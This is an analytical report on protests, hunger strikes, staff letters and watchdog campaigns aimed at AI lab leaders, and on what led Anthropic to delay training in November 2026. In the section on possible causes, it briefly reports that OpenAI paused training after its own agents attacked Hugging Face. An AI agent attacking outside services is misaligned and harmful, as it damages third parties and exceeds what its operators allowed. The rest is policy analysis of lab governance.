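Corporate action might instead increase support for a law. Dana and Nadler (2019) considered this competing hypothesis in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* for practices such as cage-free eggs. A company that changes its conduct shows that the change is practical, and it may want the same rule for its competitors. For AI, this is more plausible for testing and disclosure, which a lab can demonstrate on its own, than for a pause, which no lab has tried.

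### Naming a leader instead of a company

None of these experiments concerned AI, and they do not show whether people react differently when protesters name an executive instead of a company. The experiment on anti-Trump protests comes closest, because that movement opposed a particular person. But the demonstrators in the story obstructed Trump's supporters, so participants may have objected to the treatment of bystanders.

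If people turn against protesters mainly because they see harm to others, a campaign's method should matter more than whom it names. An open letter to Amodei disturbs no bystanders, while a demonstration at his home would. The target's reputation may matter too. Willer told Stanford Graduate School of Business that people who protest against a repressive dictatorship may keep their moral standing because they seem to be "striking back against a very immoral agent." By the same reasoning, harsh personal criticism of an AI leader should be better received by people who already think the leader has done something wrong. Nylund and colleagues plan to study how much it matters whether the target seems to deserve the protest.

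Researchers could test personal targeting directly by describing a protest at a lab, keeping the tactics and demand the same, and randomly varying whether the protesters blame the company or its chief executive. They would need about 800 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. They should ask separately about support for the protesters, the demand and a law, because support for one could rise while support for another falls.

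Even then, the public's answers would be only indirect evidence about an executive's decision. Participants usually answer soon after reading a short description, and saying they would sign a petition commits them to nothing. Altman or Amodei may care much more about the views of staff, investors and officials. A lab can ignore a fall of a few points in public sympathy more easily than a petition from hundreds of its employees. Running the same experiment with AI researchers would therefore give better evidence of the pressure on a lab's leader, although recruiting 1,600 of them would be difficult.

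## Campaigns aimed at the heads of AI labs

AI leaders have mostly responded to campaigns with statements or not at all. The main exception is Anthropic, which announced on November 30, 2026 that it had delayed training its next model. That was the eighth day of Elliot Callender's hunger strike outside its headquarters, though the strike is one of the less likely reasons for the delay.

The table places six campaigns on the five-level outcome scale. The levels describe what the leader or lab did afterward, whether or not the campaign caused it.

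| Campaign | Addressed to | Main demand | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The OpenAI Files*, June 2025 | Altman and OpenAI | Higher standards of leadership and governance | 0 |
| Hunger strike at Anthropic, September 2025 | Amodei | Stop developing frontier AI | 0 |
| Hunger strike at Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Hassabis | Say that DeepMind would stop if the other labs did | 1, four months later |
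| Stop the AI Race marches, March and July 2026 | Heads of the leading labs | Promise to pause if every other lab does | 1 at most |
| Open statement and IPO protest, November 2026 | Anthropic | Stop recursive self-improvement (RSI) | 0, or up to 3 if the delay was a response |
| Callender's hunger strike, from November 2026 | Anthropic and governments | Any one of eight conditions | 0 by December 2, with the same caveat |

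### A dossier on Sam Altman

In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, an online dossier on OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Tyler Johnston, the former egg campaigner, founded the Midas Project. The dossier collected news reports, public records and former colleagues' complaints about Altman's honesty, his outside investments and OpenAI's treatment of safety.

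Altman could deny or ignore the accusations, and the general demand for integrity contained no specific commitment for him to sign. The dossier's material on OpenAI's corporate structure was more specific, but it appeared after OpenAI had said in May 2025, following talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, that its nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general secured the enforceable terms of October 2025 through their own inquiries. The dossier may have given them useful material, but no public record shows that it changed the terms. Altman kept his job, and OpenAI later subpoenaed the Midas Project.

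Johnston had warned that attacking leaders who admit the dangers of AI could teach them to keep quiet. *The OpenAI Files* mostly avoided this problem because it criticized Altman's record rather than his candor about risk.

### Two hunger strikes and a question at Davos

Guido Reichstadter, who fasted for 30 days according to Davis, asked Amodei to give up most of what Anthropic does. Anthropic continued to train models.

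Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters the same month, inspired by Reichstadter's protest, according to TechSpot. Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major labs agreed to stop too. A lab gives up very little by making such a promise while its rivals seem unlikely to stop. Hassabis did not make the promise, and the London strike ended before the one in San Francisco.

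In January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis almost the same question at the World Economic Forum in Davos. She asked whether he would advocate for a pause, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, as quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He also said a pause would require international collaboration, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Amodei said that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get.

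Hassabis's answer closely resembles Trazzi's demand, but the strike may not have caused it. Hassabis has said he refused to sign a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because a pause would be no use unless the whole world joined, including China, and because nobody could monitor one. Chang's question assumed that everyone would join, so he could agree without changing his mind.

The answer also fell short of the demand, because Hassabis said only what he would probably advocate, not what DeepMind would do, as Trazzi had wanted. He may not have had the authority to say more, since Alphabet owns the lab.

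### Whether chief executives listen

At the Stop the AI Race marches of March and July 2026, protesters put Trazzi's demand to the heads of all the leading labs. In July, Trazzi said chief executives do listen to protesters.

The best evidence for this is what the lab leaders now say. Besides the reply at Davos, Hassabis called in July for a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the labs could coordinate a slowdown, Semafor reports. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay in September calling for slower progress, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed with it within hours.

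Leaders who once dismissed a pause now discuss the conditions for one, so they have evidently heard the argument, but it is harder to show that they heard it from protesters. Semafor connects Hassabis's proposal with Plan A, in which AI researchers suggested international cooperation and a coordinated delay. Researchers, employees and officials had easier access to Hassabis than protesters did.

Amodei also did not make the promise the marchers wanted. In his November essay, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

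### What Anthropic dropped and what it proposed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not make its next models safe enough. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. The new policy contained a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

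Critics of voluntary policies expect this kind of reversal. The original promise did not depend on what rivals did, which made it stronger than anything the marchers asked for a month later. Anthropic withdrew it as it became more likely to matter, despite the previous year's hunger strike.

Amodei moved in the other direction on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was not enough, and that labs also had to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer. He proposed three steps:

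1. Labs would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
2. Democratic governments and the industry would together control the pace of AI development.
3. The United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the other two depended on governments and rivals. By late November it had begun working with such evaluators. That is a real concession to outside checking, although the company can presumably still end the arrangement.

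Critics replied that training had not changed along with the statements. Trent pointed out that Amodei had not proposed stopping or pausing training, and thought that slowing "the frontier" would protect Anthropic from competitors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf was willing to assume Amodei's concern was genuine, but did not think the industry should regulate itself.

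Figures published in November support the critics. Anthropic had invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study its internal data and interview its staff. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the increase came from AI's help with the work. Anthropic was therefore speeding up while calling for a slowdown, though it had also given METR the access needed to find this out.

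### Why the labs cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes a joint pause risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any harm. A pause in training would limit what the labs could later sell.

Good intentions are a weak defense in antitrust cases. In the 1970s, a professional society of engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that Congress, not competitors, must decide whether competition is too dangerous in a particular industry.

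Any lab can still legally slow down alone, and others can follow if each decides independently. Labs can also legally lobby together for a law that slows them all. However, a court may infer an agreement from conduct, so a lab's public appeal to slow down is legally risky if other labs then slow down.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

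Company lawyers will take the threat of an antitrust lawsuit seriously because plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, although filing a suit doesn't prove a violation. This is a problem for the Stop the AI Race campaign, because if four competitors each announce that they will stop when the others do, a plaintiff can present the announcements as an exchange of offers. Campaigners could reduce the risk by asking each leader to promise to support a law or government order that pauses everyone.

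Labs can also use antitrust law as an excuse. It does not prevent a lab from delaying its own training, as Anthropic did in November.

### From the open statement to the delay

| Date in November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 | Public figures condemn Anthropic in an open statement |
| 19 | Anthropic's shares begin trading; about a hundred people protest at its offices, and police arrest some of them |
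| 23 | Callender starts posting daily updates from the hunger strike |
| 24 | Axios reports that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees think their strongest models are too unsafe to release |
| 26 | Several people join Callender for Thanksgiving around a table of empty plates |
| 29 | Rumors spread of a major breakthrough in codebreaking |
| 30 | Amodei announces the training delay |

The open statement called on people to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject what it described as a reckless bid for technological dominance. Signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker and cofounders of xAI and Hugging Face, according to Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The institute campaigns against extreme risks from technology, and two of its founders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, also signed. Tegmark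 accused Anthropic's executives of warning the public about RSI while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. Aguirre said the company should stop pursuing RSI and push for a law that would make its competitors stop too.

The signers did not all want the same thing. Davis attributes what appears to be the same statement partly to accelerationists, who favor faster AI development. A concession on safety could satisfy Aguirre but not someone who mainly wanted Anthropic to have less influence over AI law, so Anthropic had little reason to expect that giving in would end the criticism.

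The next day's protesters were more united. AFP's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) puts their number at around a hundred, and *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that they included AI researchers. Raemon (2026) explains in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* that their main demand was for the government to ban RSI or for labs to give it up voluntarily.

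Raemon thought Amodei had real convictions but was far too confident that Anthropic could manage recursive self-improvement safely. Raemon wrote the post largely for Anthropic's employees, and urged them to spend their time arguing with their leaders or asking politicians for a law that would stop every lab. Raemon doubted that their ordinary work could do nearly as much good.

Callender, who is 22, offered to end the hunger strike if any one of eight things happened. Anthropic could bring about two of them. It could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or it could halt all AI research and training and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Governments could bring about two more, by ratifying a treaty that halts AI development or by using executive powers in California or Washington to halt RSI in the United States. The other four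 don't require anyone to give in:

- Callender finds a better use of the time.
- Someone develops a credible new theory of how agents make decisions.
- Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
- Callender's health falls below limits set in advance.

The warning is by far the easiest condition for Anthropic to meet. Anthropic already warned investors in its IPO prospectus that AI could end humanity, though telling every customer would be more embarrassing. But a warning would not change how Anthropic trains or tests its models, so the company could end the strike with an almost entirely token response.

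Anthropic did not immediately comment when Davis asked about the strike. The training delay met none of the eight conditions, and Callender was still outside on the tenth day, December 2, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). If Anthropic adds the warning, Callender plans to take the same demand to OpenAI.

### What Anthropic did on November 30

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a proposed federal law and described what Anthropic had done in the same spirit. The company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said Anthropic mainly wanted better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. He said no security incident had prompted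 the delay, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from pretraining to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment and a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

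The training delay, staff transfers and release pause are at level 3 because they are actions that require a sacrifice. The 14-day wait stays at level 2 until Anthropic has a new model and leaves it unused for that long. The essay therefore weakens the criticism that only statements had changed.

The actions' effect on the pace of AI development is less clear. Amodei called the six-week training delay very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

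Amodei and Lifland can both be right. A six-week delay could erase half of a three-month lead for Anthropic in releasing its next model and still barely change when anyone builds a dangerous model.

The 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. Suppose each new model would speed up research by 25%. During the wait, researchers using the old model do in 14 days what they could have done in 11.2 days with the new one, so the lab loses 2.8 days per model, or two weeks over five models.

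In the AI Futures Project's own, more detailed model, the wait would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. This assumes that the policy stays in place as AI takes over more of the research. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, which Lifland expects would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

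Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making superhuman AI safe will take many years. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. The protesters could also reasonably say the waiting period falls short, since they wanted recursive self-improvement to stop and got a two-week wait.

Some readers doubted that the training delay was real. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham after such a public announcement.

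### What might have caused the delay

The dates don't establish whether Anthropic made the decision before or after the protest. If the delay is exactly six weeks and training starts in January, the original starting date was November 20 or later, so Anthropic could have decided after the protest. If the delay is longer, training might have been due to start at the beginning of November, and Anthropic probably decided before the statement was published. Amodei says only that the decision was recent.

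Either way, the hunger strike is a poor explanation, because Callender had been posting updates for only a week. In that time, Anthropic would have had to postpone a huge training run, plan the transfer of more than 100 people and approve an essay of over 4,000 words on AI legislation.

The content of the announcement is not evidence of the protesters' influence either. Anthropic did not issue a warning, ban RSI or campaign for a treaty. Its 14-day wait does limit RSI, but it resembles "deployment lags", an idea the AI Futures Project had already written about.

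There is better evidence of staff influence. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, employees of several labs signed a statement asking Washington to help develop ways to "pace" AI. Amodei used that word in the titles of both his essays. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned days before the September essay, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) covered further departures the day before the essay appeared. Protest may also have worked through the staff, since employees could have read Raemon's appeal and complained to their managers without outsiders knowing.

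Anthropic's own rules may have required some of these measures. According to Davis, Anthropic said in a November version of its IPO filing that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against RSI. If the delay and the waiting period were among those precautions, the RSP had more effect than its critics expected after February.

The IPO could have affected the timing. News of a delay before November 19 might have lowered the share price. Afterward, Anthropic had $81 billion in new money and critics who expected it to put profit first. It had already promised not to bend to business or political pressure, and a delay was a good way to show it meant this. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors did not expect the delay to do much harm. But the shares had traded for less than two weeks, and other news may have moved them.

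Anthropic also had political reasons to act. Control of Congress was about to change, and Lotz notes growing calls for new restrictions on AI. Amodei presented the company's actions as first steps toward following the law he was proposing. Legislators may be more willing to listen to a lab that already follows its own proposal.

The security explanation became more plausible on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, although Wright found no sign that the codebreaking rumors were connected with the delay. A lab with such models has a reason to protect its weights better before training a stronger model. Amodei's denial that an incident caused the delay is consistent with the security explanation, since a worrying discovery is not a security breach. Security problems can also stop training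 without a hunger strike, as when OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face (Kahn 2026).

Finally, Amodei may have chosen the delay because he believed it was right. He has worked on the risks of AI since 2016, and the delay follows from what he wrote in September. His beliefs also explain why he went no further. A LessWrong reader, RogerDearnaley, illustrated the reasoning with hypothetical odds. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if another lab does. Stopping alone would then make things worse. If a pause by every lab raised the chance to 95%, Anthropic should stop first only if it had at least a 57% chance of persuading all the others to follow. Evidence that rivals would follow could therefore change Amodei's mind.

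Amodei's convictions, staff concern and security most likely led to the decision, while the IPO and politics probably affected when and how he announced it. The November protests probably added little. A longer history of public criticism could have helped form the views of Amodei and his staff, but that effect would be very hard to measure.

### What evidence would decide

The most useful evidence would be a dated plan for the training run and the first internal message that proposed delaying it. If that message was sent before November 18, none of that month's protests caused the decision. The IPO documents might also help, because companies that sell shares must tell buyers about important developments. If Anthropic had already decided on the delay, its lawyers should have discussed whether to disclose it.

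Records of chip use could show whether the delay was real. If the chips reserved for pretraining were used in December to train other models for release, the skeptics on LessWrong were right to doubt it. Anthropic's embedded evaluators may be able to check this, if the company lets them publish what they find.

The most useful testimony would come from people who opposed the delay, because they would remember which arguments defeated them. If an executive who lost the debate recalled colleagues worrying about the protesters outside, that would be better evidence that the protesters influenced the decision than anything Amodei is likely to write.

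The next evidence may come in January. If Anthropic misses its security or alignment goals and extends the delay while rivals release new models, the safety explanation will look much stronger. If it starts training on schedule without publishing what improved, outsiders will have little reason to think safety was the main reason for the delay.

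## Changes at AI labs after pressure from staff, customers, watchdogs and law

Some earlier changes at AI labs are easier to trace than Anthropic's training delay, because a single event set off each one and the lab responded within days or weeks. Employees, customers, watchdog groups and officials applied most of the pressure, though several episodes also embarrassed Sam Altman.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

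Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Vox, which exposed the agreements on May 17, reported that this equity was likely worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024). Jacob Hilton, a former employee, said he had signed only to keep his equity (Fortune, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, said he had given his up to stay free to speak.

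Altman apologized the next day in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. He called it "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai".

On May 22, Altman and two other executives answered questions at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, six days after the first report, OpenAI confirmed that it had removed the wording from its standard contract. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes a message telling former employees that they would keep their equity whether or not they had signed. Quartz reports that OpenAI also released them from the promise not to criticize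 it, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

Vox had found company documents with Altman's signature that seemed to contradict his account, though he may have signed them without noticing the provision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized internally and said the team had caught the problem about a month earlier, according to Business Insider. OpenAI might therefore have eventually fixed the wording on its own, but the agreements still bound people like Hilton when Vox published.

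This is the clearest case of an AI leader admitting embarrassment and then granting nearly everything critics wanted. But staff were complaining too, and two prominent researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that week. The concession also required little of OpenAI, which by Altman's account had never used the power it gave up.

The change at OpenAI seems to have lasted. Twelve former employees criticized the company in a court filing in 2025, and three more did so in a public letter in October 2026. But the whole industry did not change at once. In July 2026, outside reviewers were still criticizing Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

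### State officials and OpenAI's nonprofit

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware began investigating. Johnston then set up a form for people to write to them, having found almost no earlier attempts by the public to lobby state attorneys general. He did not expect them to block the plan, but thought close scrutiny could change its terms.

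On April 11, 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them comment on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that they accused the company of betraying the mission that had attracted them. One of them, who had moved to Anthropic, alleged that Altman had lied to staff about the company's exit agreements.

OpenAI reversed its plan on May 5, a little over four months after announcing it and 24 days after the former employees' filing. The enforceable terms took almost another six months. Johnston's forecast was about right, since the restructuring went ahead but the nonprofit kept formal control.

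The former employees and letter writers could give the attorneys general arguments and make it politically safer for them to act. But the attorneys general had opened their inquiries before Johnston's letters arrived, and only they could threaten to stop the deal. At least one of their terms has already had an effect, since it led to Christiano's appointment to the foundation's board.

### The Pentagon contract and QuitGPT

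OpenAI responded faster when customers and staff objected to its work for the military. On February 27, 2026, it announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic had just refused terms it thought would allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and a boycott campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT.

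Three days later, Altman said OpenAI should not have rushed the deal, and he announced new wording barring the intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. By the end of that week, OpenAI was reportedly negotiating for more safeguards, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

Only about three dozen people attended the QuitGPT protest outside OpenAI's headquarters on March 3, after Altman had announced the first revision. Online anger had started earlier, and Reddit posts about quitting ChatGPT got tens of thousands of votes. Many of the protesters had already switched away from ChatGPT.

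Lost subscriptions alone probably did not worry OpenAI much. If a million people had canceled a $20 monthly plan, the company would have lost $240 million a year, or about 1% of its annualized revenue of $25 billion. Its reputation with employees may have mattered more. In a leaked memo, Dario Amodei wrote that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because it "cared about placating employees", and called its safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". Amodei was a competitor in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and he later apologized for the memo's tone. If he was right, staff pressure won only a weak concession.

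Outsiders cannot tell how well the new wording has worked, because OpenAI has not published the full contract. The wording also did not stop the broader trend toward allowing military uses. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned such uses, and all had reversed those bans by 2026.

Meanwhile, the government was applying pressure in the opposite direction. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and gave military contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's AI. Any lab offered a similar contract now has to weigh the risk of a boycott if it accepts against the risk of similar punishment if it refuses.

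### Child safety after a death

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later, it promised parental controls, which it released on September 29, 34 days after the lawsuit.

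Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off some features. OpenAI may also alert them if it detects signs of acute distress in the teenager. The controls work only if the family sets them up, and a teenager can unlink the accounts, though the parent receives a notice. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages so that it could apply some protections automatically. The protections had therefore grown since the lawsuit, even as attention moved on.

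Naming Altman as a defendant may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but the company also faced considerable pressure from other sources. In early September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about children's safety while they were deciding whether to allow its restructuring. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI companions a few days later. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, since parents and schools are potential customers.

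Officials have also obtained a promise directly from Altman. OpenAI had failed to tell Canadian police about worrying activity by the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In March 2026, the Canadian government said Altman had agreed to take immediate steps to improve how the company notifies police, according to Platformer. Unlike a protester making the same request, the government could threaten OpenAI with a new law.

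### Watchdogs and published promises

In 2024, the Midas Project aimed its first major campaign at Cognition, a small company that sells Devin, an AI agent that writes and runs code. Cognition had published nothing on how it tested for dangerous uses and had not answered the group's emails. The campaign asked the public to demand that Cognition adopt the kind of testing-based safety policy that larger labs already had.

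Johnston picked Cognition because its product seemed risky, the company was behind others on safety, and he thought it was too small to ignore a campaign. Animal advocates had also started with small targets, working up from local restaurants to McDonald's. One reader objected that Cognition mostly built on other companies' models, so the greater danger was elsewhere. Another thought AI companies feared losing employees more than bad publicity, and suggested appealing to staff, investors and regulators.

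The campaign does not seem to have succeeded. Cognition is not among the dozen companies whose policies appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* sets rules for customers and encourages them to review the product's output, but does not commit the company to testing for dangerous capabilities. Nothing links the policy to the campaign.

Governments got more companies to publish policies for managing severe risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised Britain and South Korea that they would adopt such policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Johnston published a tracker that graded the policies, much as animal advocates track cage-free pledges. The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise.

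xAI, for example, published only a draft by the deadline. It said it would finish the policy by May, missed that date too, and published a final version in August. The Midas Project drew attention to the second missed deadline, so it may have hurried the company along. But a year later, reviewers found that nothing in xAI's policy connected a dangerous test result to a decision about releasing the model. xAI had produced the document without the commitment that would make it useful.

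An earlier set of promises had a similar record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. The scores are based on what companies have disclosed, so a lab with good but secret security would score badly.

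### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without the safety report it usually published for a major model. Critics pointed out that Google had promised the White House, and later the Seoul summit, to be open about its models' risks. Google replied that the release was experimental. It published a short report about three weeks later, and several outside experts complained that the report had too little detail to judge the model's safety.

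The criticism continued after Google had published. In June, PauseAI, which wants to halt development of more powerful AI, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November with a safety report and a separate assessment of severe risks, as critics had wanted. The timing is consistent with both their campaign and a change in the law. California had passed a bill in September requiring large AI developers, starting in January 2026, to publish a safety report by the time they release a new model. Google had also signed a European code of practice that calls for documentation of severe risks. The critics may have gotten Google to comply a few weeks early, but the law gives it a reason to keep publishing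 after the campaign ends.

### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies since late 2024, when it published its *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Outside experts give each company letter grades in six areas, and the institute converts these grades to a scale where 4 is an A and 2 is a C. The later scores in the table come from the July 2025 *AI Safety Index* (2025), the December 2025 edition and the *AI Safety Index* (2026).

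| Company | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |

Four of the six companies score higher than they did in the first edition. Nearly all of Anthropic's gain and about four-fifths of OpenAI's came between the first two editions, and the three leading labs' scores fell slightly in the latest one. These declines are too small to mean much. If one of the seven reviewers had graded a company a step lower in every area, its score would have fallen by about 0.04. The institute also changes what it measures, and added two indicators between the last two editions.

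The institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions and that more than half had answered it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives the number as five of nine, but Cumming (2025) reports that five of eight took part in the previous edition, so participation had not grown. Answering the survey is also a small concession that can raise a company's grade for openness.

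In July 2026, the reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors did. The companies had published fuller safety policies, but approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe explain those policies at least as well as bad grades do.

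Companies can also dismiss the grades as partisan, since the institute is a campaign group and one reviewer, David Krueger, was at the March protest outside OpenAI. Mistral, which came last, argues that the method penalizes companies that let customers modify their models. Still, the index placed Anthropic first and OpenAI second, so the reviewers' hostility to the AI race did not stop them from distinguishing between labs. Their latest advice also includes specific changes, such as removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule its internal safety advisers. If OpenAI does this without a law requiring it, the case that the index influences labs will be much stronger.

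### What employees can get from their leaders

Employees have shown that they can reverse a major decision at a lab. In the 2023 revolt that brought Altman back, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The threat worked because the employees were nearly unanimous and hard to replace, and because Microsoft had offered them jobs. They also had money at stake, since OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion.

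However, the employees demanded the return of their chief executive, not safer AI. No group of employees has made a comparable threat over safety.

The largest statement by lab employees about safety, "Pacing the Frontier" (July 28, 2026), called on the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of those he had talked to "don't want a pause".

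The signers included Amodei, several other Anthropic cofounders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It was partly a joint appeal by staff and executives to the government, so the executives who signed were not giving in to anyone. The appeal may also have helped employees by showing them how many colleagues at rival labs were worried.

The statement's language did spread. Korbak and colleagues credit their co-author Jasmine Wang of OpenAI with coining the term "pacing". Amodei signed the statement before using the word in his essays, so he probably got it from researchers rather than protesters.

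Employees had become more worried by November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, some of whom thought the problems were fixable. Anthropic paused general releases six days after the article, but its managers had presumably heard these worries before Axios did, so the private complaints are a more likely cause than the article.

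Amodei describes a quieter form of employee influence. He says that many people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this part of a "Race to the Top", in which labs compete to be more responsible.

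The mechanism is plausible, especially for inexpensive practices. Suppose losing a researcher to a rival costs a lab $5 million. A practice that costs $20 million a year would then be worth adopting if it wins over four researchers a year. A delay that costs $1 billion would have to win over 200.

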